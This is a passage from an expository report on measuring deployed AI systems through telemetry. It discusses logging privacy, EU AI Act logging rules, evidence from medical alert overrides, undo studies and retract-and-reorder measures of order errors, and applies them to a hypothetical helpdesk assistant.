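Existing tools can make it quick to set up recording of the model's side of an interaction. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source program for tracing AI systems, in about 32 person-hours over two working days. When a customer reported an error, its developers could then trace what had happened. But the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the person who had used the system. Identifying individual users would require changing how they log in and might conflict with their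 privacy.

### Privacy and its price

The record for ticket 48213 contains information about both the customer and the staff member. Hulten advises removing names, addresses, card numbers and users' own text from stored telemetry as far as possible. A company should also delete data after a reasonable time, use it only for the purpose it was collected for, and tell customers what it keeps and how to opt out. Each of these protections makes some problems harder to diagnose.

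Leaving the customer's message out of the record loses the most information. Without it, engineers can count how often staff moved tickets from billing to passwords, but they can't judge whether the original label or the correction was right. Reviewers who check an audit sample also need the message. But messages can contain customers' passwords and details of their illnesses and debts.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes three ways to handle message text. By default, the software records none. A team can also store it with the rest of the telemetry, which suits testing before release. For live products with sensitive data or a large volume, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the record. The company can then let many people see the counts and only a few read the messages. The helpdesk might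 delete messages after 30 days, have reviewers check a sample before then, and keep only their verdicts. If someone discovered a problem in the third month, engineers could still tell from the counts when it began, but they couldn't read the tickets that first showed it.

Storing totals instead of individual records protects people better still. In Hulten's example, a company counts the users who undo an automated action each day, then deletes the raw data. The count takes up the same space however many users there are. But nobody can break down an old total in a new way. If engineers began to suspect in May that the assistant was misfiling tickets in Portuguese, an April total that combined all languages wouldn't help them check. Some companies instead use software to sort conversations into groups, so that analysts can study the groups without reading individual conversations.

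Customers who opt out of having their data stored may be the ones with the most sensitive problems. If so, the helpdesk would have the least evidence about the tickets where a mistake could do the most harm.

Staff have a different worry, that the telemetry will be used to grade them. Young argues for measuring only groups above a minimum size, because scoring individuals would turn the measurements into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depend on. At the helpdesk, staff who thought a manager was counting their corrections might stop making them, and the share of changed categories would fall even though the assistant hadn't improved. Yet if one new employee made half of all the changes, engineers would want to know that before blaming the model. As a compromise, the company could replace names with random codes that change every month and report results only for teams. Engineers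 could then spot the unusual employee within a month, but they couldn't trace how one person's trust in the assistant changed over a year.

### European rules for high-risk systems

For some products, the law sets a minimum for what a company must record. The European Union's AI Act has special duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and AI with a safety role in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An assistant that only sorts helpdesk tickets and drafts replies would probably not count as high-risk.

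High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help people to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor the system's operation. (The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

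The Act specifies exactly what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. A European standard on logging may eventually provide that guidance. Its draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

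Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, and authorities can demand any logs the provider controls if they give reasons. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking compliance automatically, treats logging only a sample of events as a gap. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 does not mention sampling. Still, the cautious course for a high-risk system is to log every interaction and sample from the full log for analysis.

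Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires a provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Monitoring should be proportionate to the system's risks, and the provider must have a written plan for it. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template.

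In July 2026 the European Union postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, delays of 16 and 12 months according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

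The start date for monitoring is less clear, because Article 72 is in a chapter that the postponement does not mention. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products. But the monitoring is meant to check that systems meet requirements that do not yet apply, so it is hard to say what a provider must do in the meantime.

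Keeping a log does not fulfil the separate duty of human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that high-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively during use, and that deployers must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight.

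*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the usual contents of logs, such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, are not enough. It proposes also recording when a person exercised oversight, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who made the final decision. Suppose a hiring system ranks an applicant near the bottom and a manager rejects them. An investigator could use a log of inputs and outputs to work out why the applicant ranked so low, but not whether the manager opened the application before rejecting it.

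## When users ignore a prediction

When a helpdesk worker writes a reply from scratch instead of using the AI's draft, the log shows a prediction that nobody acted on. The draft may have been wrong, or the worker may not have looked at it, or may have already known what to write.

People ignore predictions for at least six reasons, and most of these need different fixes. If staff use a draft an hour after it appears, the draft doesn't need fixing.

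| Why the user did not act | What the record would show | Example at the helpdesk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see it | No time of exposure | The panel with the draft stayed closed |
| Saw it too late | Exposure after the user had acted | The draft loaded after the reply had gone |
| It was wrong | A reviewer finds an error | The draft gives the wrong refund deadline |
| It was right but not needed | The user's own action matches it, or an earlier action had settled the matter | The staff member had already phoned the customer |
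| It was right but the user distrusted it | A reviewer finds no error, and the user took a slower or worse route | The staff member looks up an answer that the draft already contains |
| The user put it off | The same user acts on it at a later exposure | The staff member sends the draft after lunch |

Exposure times alone identify drafts that staff missed or saw too late. Somebody has to check whether a draft was wrong or just unnecessary by comparing it with the reply that staff sent instead. Distrust is the hardest reason to establish, because sceptical staff and hurried staff leave much the same record. Patterns over many tickets help. If one team uses 10% of the drafts it sees and another team with similar tickets uses 45%, draft quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

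Logging what people do next also helps. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that doctors opened in their own time. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 34% of them. The figure was 55% for alerts that recommended a medication and 28% for those that only gave information. Since the latter required no action, a team needed the log of later steps to tell whether anyone had followed them up.

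Postponing a reminder can inflate the count of ignored predictions, because the same reminder appears again later. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* describes a screening reminder in cancer clinics that appeared 2.7 times on average for every screening staff completed, and 12.7 times in one clinic. An analyst who treated each appearance as a separate prediction would conclude that staff ignored 63% of them on average and 92% in that clinic, even if they eventually completed every screening. Counting tasks is safer than counting appearances. Postponing also saved almost no time on the day, since staff spent an average of 52 seconds per visit putting the reminder off and 53 seconds completing it.

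### The helpdesk's unused drafts

Suppose, again with invented figures, that in another month the assistant produces 200,000 drafts, and staff see 140,000 of them and use 56,000. Then 72% of all drafts go unused, but only 60% (84,000) of the drafts that staff see.

Reviewers now check a random 400 of the 84,000 drafts that staff saw but did not use, and find that 120 (30%) are wrong. At that rate, about 25,200 of the unused drafts are wrong, which is 18% of the 140,000 exposures. With a sample of this size, the true figure is probably between 15% and 21%.

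Errors in the drafts can therefore explain at most 18 of the 60 percentage points. The true figure may be lower, because staff may have ignored some of the wrong drafts without reading them. The assistant's overall error rate may be higher than 18%, because staff may also have sent some wrong drafts.

If every draft that staff used was right, they used 49% of the 114,800 right drafts they saw. At that rate, correcting all the wrong drafts would add about 12,000 used drafts a month. Showing staff the 60,000 unseen drafts would add about 24,000 if staff used them at the present rate of 40%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the engineers should fix the screen first.

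### Overrides of medical alerts

The best evidence on ignored predictions comes from hospitals, where researchers can read the patient's chart and judge whether the doctor was right to ignore a warning. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and may show a warning, such as one about an allergy. Most of these alerts use fixed rules instead of machine learning. The exact rates at which doctors ignore them will not carry over to an AI product, but its users also get messages of uncertain value in the middle of other work.

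*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, whose average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In studies where reviewers judged whether the overrides were appropriate, they approved of 29% to 100% on average. For single types of alert, the share they approved of was sometimes even lower.

One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients in the United States. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts that suggested a change because of the patient's kidney function. Reviewers then judged a sample of the overrides, finding 92% appropriate for the allergy alerts and 12% for the kidney alerts. Applied to every 100 alerts, the results look like this:

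| Type of alert | Doctor followed it | Doctor was right to override | Doctor was wrong to override |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allergy | 23 | 71 | 6 |
| Kidney function | 22 | 9 | 69 |

A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat allergy and kidney alerts alike. Switching both off would remove a mostly sound kidney warning, while forcing doctors to obey both would block about 71 reasonable prescriptions for every 100 allergy alerts. The hospital would do better to show fewer allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney ones.

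Another hospital can't assume these percentages apply to it. Poly and colleagues also include an intensive care study in which doctors overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. Judgements of what is appropriate also vary. Some of Nanji's co-researchers studied kidney alerts for outpatients over the same three years and found almost the same override rate, 78.2%, but judged 29.4% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which mainly shows that they applied the same criteria consistently.

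The judgements about which overrides were appropriate seem to reflect real differences in risk to patients. In the intensive-care study, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found a different ranking at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were the least often appropriate, at 62% for one type of alert and 43% for another. The 79% may not represent all overrides, because the sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, while warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often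 doctors overrode it raises the estimate to about 87%, but that figure depends heavily on the 37 duplicate-drug overrides in the sample.

### Eleven alerts out of 1,500

Overrides tend to come from a small number of alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted users' work at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. It excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

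The researchers showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff. The one overridden most, almost 300,000 times in six months, reminded doctors to check which medicines a new patient took at home. It appeared when a doctor opened the list of medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it. The alert was correct, since the list was unchecked, but it came at the wrong moment. The panel traced four other alerts to regulatory requirements, which a hospital must follow even if staff find them annoying.

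Overrides had risen sharply for three of the eleven alerts during the period. One of these alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at a single site, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 and began requiring them only around high-risk patients. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software.

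Interviews revealed more causes. The alert originally gave infection-control administrators a list of patients to check, but it was later changed to interrupt nurses, who felt the task was not theirs. Many nurses at that site were new, and its patients were unusually complicated. The researchers recommended showing the alert silently, and only to the administrators. They did not measure how much each cause contributed, so the masking policy may explain only part of the jump.

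A team that logs only its own releases could miss a change in policy or staffing that leads users to ignore predictions. Suppose the helpdesk's company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. From that day, every draft that mentions the old period is wrong, even though the model, prompt and interface haven't changed. The team should keep a dated list of policy and staffing changes next to its list of software versions.

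### The reasons people give

Asking users why they ignored a prediction can reveal little. At the Saudi hospitals, the software required doctors to pick a reason from a menu whenever they overrode an alert. In 38% of cases they picked "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% they picked "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Doctors typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those comments were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

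The reasons users give for ignoring a warning can be untrue. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked the reasons given in American primary care for overriding warnings that two drugs may interact. In 121 overrides that reviewers had considered acceptable, the prescriber had promised to "monitor as recommended". The charts showed that the prescriber ordered the necessary test in time in only 43 of these cases (36%). A team relying on the stated reasons would have recorded all 121 warnings as heeded. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so it may exaggerate the problem.

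Conversely, a person who gives no reason may still have had one. In the same study, prescribers chose "other" and wrote nothing for 80 overrides. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these overrides, most often that the patient had taken the two drugs together before.

The comments users do write can reveal faults that counts would not. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found that a logical error had made the alert miss some of the insulin patients had already received.

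Reading every comment is difficult because there can be so many. Users at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 in a year. Liu and colleagues, who work there, had two doctors and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, separately summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For completeness, GPT-4 scored 3.4 and the doctors scored 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy. The experts found no invented content. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models would probably do at least as well.

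A summary like this is a good way to collect hypotheses. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the main reasons and a few example comments for each, but they didn't ask for counts, so a reader would learn that some doctors found the alert mistimed without learning how many. People who comment may also be unrepresentative, like people who leave ratings. Nobody in the study changed an alert and tested whether it worked better.

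### Following advice without clicking on it

An ignored prediction may still have influenced the user. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics of an alert about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert recommended starting a drug or raising its dose, and offered an order ready for the doctor to sign. For doctors in the comparison group, the software ran the same rules but didn't display the alert.

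Doctors overrode 60% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 15%. But doctors who saw the alert ordered what it recommended for 49.9% of patients, versus 34.6% in the comparison group, and their patients' blood pressure fell further. Many of the doctors had evidently dismissed the alert and later placed the order themselves, so the override rate understated the alert's effect.

The timing explains much of this. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, often before the two had spoken. Doctors most often overrode it because they wanted to measure the blood pressure again. One doctor asked, in capital letters, for someone to remove an alert that prevented them from starting a visit. Similarly, a doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that people open a chart with a specific goal and that anything else can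 wait.

Forcing users to respond also has drawbacks. The doctors had to accept the alert, postpone it or justify overriding it before they could continue, and in four cases a doctor seems to have ordered a drug from the alert by mistake. One patient noticed an unfamiliar medicine in a visit summary and wrote to ask about it.

The researchers could not have learned from the override log alone that the alert was working. They also needed a group of doctors who did not see it. The helpdesk could run a similar test by hiding drafts on a random 5% of tickets, then comparing those tickets with the rest on how long staff take and how often customers write again. An easier but weaker check is to compare each unused draft with the reply that staff sent. If the reply repeats an unusual sequence of steps from a draft that was on screen for a minute, the staff member probably read the draft.

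### Whether people ignore the right predictions

If people mostly ignored wrong predictions and followed right ones, an ignored prediction would be a useful sign of error. Researchers can rarely test this on live decisions, because they would have to show people wrong predictions deliberately. However, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed wrong predictions to people making live decisions.

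Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of neglect or abuse. Since August 2016 they have seen a model's risk score, from 1 to 20. If the model predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, the software marks an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. For a time, some of the model's inputs were wrong, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

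Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those the software had marked in error. They corrected more strongly for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest. Workers showed little sign of correcting for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

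These workers ignored wrong predictions more often than correct ones, but a single override was still weak evidence of an error. They declined 34% of all cases marked mandatory and 43% of those marked by mistake. By Bayes' rule, a declined mark was therefore about 1.26 times (0.43 ÷ 0.34) as likely to be wrong as the average mark. If one mark in ten was wrong, about 13 in 100 of the declined ones were. Workers had many other reasons to decline, including what the caller had told them.

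Workers were also well placed to notice errors, because they could still look up the correct data in the county's records and had learned the job before the score existed. The study compared the displayed score with what the model would have produced from correct inputs, so it shows that people can notice the effects of bad data. It provides little evidence about whether they notice when the model makes a wrong prediction from correct data.

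*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives a much less hopeful account of human judgement. It cites laboratory studies in which people usually chose the wrong moments to depart from an algorithm's advice, and evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which leads to more detention. Some people may be better than others at deciding when to depart from the advice, however. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they picked out what was relevant in the additional information they had.

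Some of the disagreement probably arises because users have information that the model lacked. At the helpdesk, a staff member with the customer's invoice open will notice if a draft quotes the wrong amount. The same person may use a draft that misstates consumer law and ignore one that states it correctly. The team should therefore measure separately, for each kind of ticket, how well ignoring a draft predicts that the draft is wrong.

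### Alert fatigue

"Alert fatigue" is the usual name for people responding less to warnings when they receive too many. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, points out that an override may instead reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision, so a high override rate is not enough to diagnose alert fatigue.

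Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue on records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. One was overload, in which people get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other was that people grow numb to an alert over time. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient, but the number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, though it would have been expected to if clinicians were growing numb to them.

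*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh et al., 2022) found stronger signs of habit in a Singapore hospital. It studied an alert that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The alert reappeared every time anyone opened the patient's record until somebody answered it, so it appeared more than 30 times per patient on average. Doctors dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 73% of them in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is hardly long enough to read the text. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

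The researchers gave each doctor a habit strength between 0 and 1, and updated it after every alert:

new strength = old strength + α × (action − old strength)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.1, a doctor who starts with a habit strength of 0 and dismisses ten alerts in a row reaches 0.65. One proper response lowers the strength to 0.59, and two more dismissals raise it above 0.65 again. In the hospital's data, when habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

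A doctor who opens the same record for the eighth time may ignore the alert out of habit, or because they decided what to do about the catheter the first time. The second reason might also explain why Ancker and colleagues found an effect of repeats but no general decline. In either case, the remedy is to stop repeating an alert to someone who has already considered it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests letting doctors "snooze" such a warning for a year.

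People may keep responding to alerts even when many are false alarms. TREWS is a machine-learned system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, though they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a rival product, the Epic Sepsis Model. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems differ in too many ways to identify a single cause.

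Once users routinely dismiss warnings, the override rate is a poor measure of whether they are missing the important ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists reviewed overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. If the reviewed overrides were typical and prescribers had also heeded every alert that deserved it, the override rate would have fallen only to 85%.

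## When users reverse an action

Ignoring a draft takes no effort, but to move a misfiled ticket, a staff member has to notice the wrong category, find a better one in the menu and select it. People rarely do that without a reason, so a reversal is usually stronger evidence of a problem than an ignored prediction. The strength of that evidence depends on how much work the reversal takes. If designers replaced the helpdesk's menu with a one-click "undo", staff would probably correct more of the assistant's errors, but they would also reverse more categories without good reason.

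Some reversals have nothing to do with errors. People try things to see what happens and then undo them. They also change their plans. A manager might accept a meeting time proposed by an assistant, then cancel an hour later because a client has called. People also reverse actions when they learn something new, such as when a customer's second message changes where a ticket belongs.

The best measurements of how often reversals point to real problems come from studies of drawing software and hospital orders. In both cases people were reversing their own actions, not an AI's, so a team has to adapt the methods before using them on an AI product.

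### Undo and erase in SketchUp

*Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (Akers, Simpson and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people's use of undo and erase could reveal design flaws in SketchUp, a 3D modelling program. The 35 participants ranged from complete beginners to professional modellers, and each spent 15 minutes copying a picture of a bridge or a room. The software logged every undo and erase, and participants could click a button to report a problem.

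The researchers then cut a 20-second clip from the screen recording around each of these events, merging clips that overlapped. Participants watched their clips in pairs and explained what had happened. The listener in each pair asked questions until the explanation was clear, because people who had talked alone into a microphone in earlier trials had given abrupt and awkward accounts.

This produced 353 clips. The researchers discarded 29 that were unclear or that the participant could not remember. Of the remaining 324 clips, 64 (20%) were false alarms that contained no problem. Erasing caused 63 of these, undo caused none, and the other came from a participant who clicked the report button by accident.

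Erase did badly because erasing is a normal part of drawing. Participants drew temporary lines to help them align shapes, then erased the lines afterwards. More than half of the 113 erase clips were false alarms. A team should therefore count each type of reversal separately. At the helpdesk, a staff member who deletes the greeting from a draft may just prefer their own, but one who moves a ticket to another category is more likely to be correcting a mistake.

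From the remaining clips, a researcher identified 95 distinct problems. Three raters scored each one for how many users would encounter it and how much trouble it would cause, and classed 25 as severe. Undo and erase together revealed 74 of the 95 problems, including 23 of the severe ones. The other 21, including two severe ones, were found only through reports. Problems found through all three of undo, erase and reports had a median severity nearly twice that of problems found through only one.

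Participants often undid or erased something without reporting a problem, and on 52 occasions they suggested why. In 30 cases they blamed themselves, although the researchers had repeatedly told them that the study was testing the software. In 16 cases they thought the problem was too minor, and in six they forgot to report it. The researchers warn that people are not very good at explaining their own behaviour. But self-blame would also keep users of an AI product from complaining, since someone who thinks they worded a question badly may never give the answer a thumbs-down.

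The researchers used a loose standard when they counted 23 of 25 severe problems as found. A problem qualified if it appeared in a single clip from one participant, even if it had only happened in the same few seconds as an unrelated undo. Undo was a good guide to where people were struggling, but somebody still had to watch the clip to learn why. One participant, for example, pressed undo after trying to move a shape that had not moved, to make sure that nothing had changed.

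The researchers also gave participants precise tasks so that they would not change their minds about what to draw. Users do change their minds in ordinary use, so live telemetry will probably produce more false alarms. Akers and colleagues advise against applying their results outside the laboratory.

### Retract and reorder

Hospital researchers have developed a more exact method, called "retract-and-reorder", that works on live data. When a doctor orders a drug for the wrong patient, notices, cancels the order and places it again for the right patient, the hospital's software logs each step. A program can then search the log for the whole sequence. The National Quality Forum, an American body that evaluates health care measures, endorsed the version for wrong-patient orders in 2015. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer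 and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build measures for other kinds of order error.

The first step is to define the sequence to look for, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it and soon places another that differs in one respect. The detail that changed, whether patient, drug or dose, suggests what was wrong with the first order.

The replacement matters because a cancelled order alone doesn't show why the clinician cancelled it. In 2018, clinicians in Spector and colleagues' health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 (1.8%) within 30 minutes. They reordered 11,537 of these for a different patient. The researchers put this share at 3.6%, but their counts give 3.0%. Clinicians reordered another 28% or 29% for the same patient with a detail changed. The researchers give a total of 112,114 for this group, but their figures for drugs and other orders add up to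 108,083. The rest, about two-thirds, were a mixture of wrong choices, errors that needed no new order, and cancellations unrelated to errors.

Next, the researchers set time windows, because the sooner someone cancels an order, the more likely it is to have been a mistake. A review by Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, includes a study in which 66% of drug orders that clinicians stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, compared with 55% of those they stopped within two hours. The study was small, so chance could explain some of the difference. Spector and colleagues looked at orders that clinicians cancelled up to 12 hours after placing them, and found that more than half of the cancellations came within the first 30 minutes. After these quick cancellations, clinicians took 1.4 minutes on average to place the new order.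 For new measures of drug errors, Spector and colleagues start with windows of 30 minutes to cancel and 10 minutes to reorder. The wrong-patient measure allows 10 minutes for each.

The researchers then check the events by interviewing the clinicians involved. A program searches for new sequences every half hour and sends the details to a researcher, who phones the clinician as soon as possible and always within six hours. The researcher asks open questions about what happened, why, and what could have prevented it, so the clinician doesn't have to begin by admitting a mistake. To avoid pestering clinicians, the researchers don't call anyone who has completed or declined an interview in the past three months.

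Asking users to pick a reason from a menu would take less effort than phoning them, but the answers would be much less reliable. Garrod and colleagues describe hospitals whose software asks clinicians why they are cancelling an order. In one study, "wrong patient" was the true reason only about 48% of the time that clinicians chose it. In two others, the selected reasons were accurate 70% and 80% of the time.

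Phoning clinicians soon after the event also changed what researchers believed about the causes. Interruptions explained 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders. Focus groups and surveys had led the researchers to think that the main cause was clicking on a neighbouring name in a list, but this explained only 10.6%, so spacing out the names would have addressed about a tenth of the problem.

After the interviews, two clinicians independently judge whether each event was an error of the type the measure is meant to detect, and a third settles disagreements. They count an event as a false alarm if they are unsure. The positive predictive value is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of events investigated. Garrod and colleagues report a value of 76.2% for the wrong-patient measure.

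Finally, the researchers look for patterns among the false alarms and change the search to exclude them. For example, they exclude split doses, because a doctor who cancels an order for 40 mg of a drug and places two orders for 20 mg hasn't changed the total dose. They also consider the size of the change. A doctor who changes an insulin order from 29 units to 30 may be making the dose easier to give, but one who changes it from 3 units to 30 has probably corrected an error. After changing the search, the researchers may need to do more interviews, because the old positive predictive value may no longer apply.

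### How long to allow

Spector and colleagues use a measure of orders with the wrong frequency, such as a drug ordered twice a day instead of once, to illustrate how to choose time windows. They searched 6.2 million orders.

| Minutes to cancel | Minutes to reorder | Confirmed errors among events investigated | Positive predictive value | Events found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2 | 72 of 80 | 90% | 5,643 |
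| 5 | 10 | 78 of 89 | 88% | 6,184 |
| 30 | 2 | 117 of 135 | 87% | 11,982 |
| 30 | 10 | 130 of 151 | 86% | 13,186 |

If the interviewed cases are typical, the shortest windows find about 5,080 real errors and 560 false alarms. The longest find more than twice as many real errors, about 11,350, along with about 1,830 false alarms. Most of the gain comes from giving people longer to cancel. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because with so few interviews the plausible ranges overlap, at 81% to 96% for the shortest windows and 80% to 91% for the longest.

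An engineer who wants 50 clear examples to study can use short windows. Someone testing a remedy needs as many events as possible. The researchers calculate that a trial using the longest windows would need less than half the sample size of one using the shortest.

In one such test, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, 2020) counted wrong-patient sequences in 2.6 million orders at an emergency department in Boston. There were 186 per 100,000 orders when the screen had no photograph of the patient and 133 when it had one, or 28% fewer. The hospital had not assigned the photographs at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. Adjusting for this and other differences made the association stronger.

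American safety guidance had recommended letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Spector and colleagues describe a randomised trial of this restriction, with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Clinicians limited to one record made no fewer wrong-patient errors than those who could open four. Without an automatic measure, researchers could hardly have collected enough errors to test the recommendation.

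A change in the product can also affect how often people notice mistakes. Photographs might help a doctor realise, just after placing an order, that it is for the wrong person. That would add to the count of corrected errors, so the true benefit of the photographs may be larger than the measured 28%. A change that kept people from noticing or correcting mistakes, such as moving the helpdesk's category menu to a second page, would be more worrying because it would look like an improvement.

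### Errors that nobody corrected

Retract-and-reorder finds only mistakes that clinicians caught before they reached the patient, not those that did harm. Spector and colleagues defend this by arguing that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach patients and have the same causes. If so, a remedy that reduces one should reduce the other, and researchers can detect the effect much sooner by counting near misses.

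This argument is more convincing for some errors than for others. A doctor who clicks on the wrong name may notice a minute later, but one who doesn't know the right dose has no reason to look again and will probably cancel the order only if a colleague objects. Slips like the wrong click are therefore likely to make up a larger share of corrected errors than of all errors. A hospital that studied only corrected errors might redesign its menus without realizing that it also needed to teach its doctors about dosage.

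The search also requires the same clinician to cancel and replace the order, so it misses corrections by other people. Garrod and colleagues describe a study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the wrong drug orders that were discovered. Spector and colleagues suggest extending their method to cases such as a supervisor correcting a trainee's order.

### Adapting the method to an AI's actions

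Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders, which an AI team would want to study. When an assistant takes an action and a person reverses it, the search has to link the steps by ticket or patient, because different parties take them. It should include corrections from anyone who could reasonably make them. If the assistant repeats its action after a person has reversed it, the search should count the whole chain as one error.

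The helpdesk should measure the delay from exposure, because a staff member may not open a ticket until hours after the assistant filed it, whereas a doctor knows about an order as soon as they place it. In the example record for ticket 48213, the assistant chose billing at 09:14:07, the category came into view at 09:20:15, and the staff member changed it 41 seconds later. A search limited to the five minutes after the assistant's action would miss this correction.

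Interviews also settle less when a staff member moves a ticket. A doctor knows best which patient they had in mind, so if they say they picked the wrong one, they did. A staff member who moves a ticket from billing to passwords is giving an opinion about where it belongs, and may be wrong. They can explain in an interview why they moved it, but someone else must judge the assistant's choice against the message as it stood when the assistant read it.

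People are also more likely to check their own work than an automatic action they may not know about. They may therefore reverse a smaller share of an AI's errors than of their own, and the team would need to audit a sample of the AI's actions to estimate how many errors users left in place.

### Appeals by the people affected

Some systems make or influence decisions about people who never use them. A patient can't undo an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, but the patient or their doctor can ask the insurer to reverse it. Appealing takes much more effort than changing a category in a menu, and sick people may have little energy for it.

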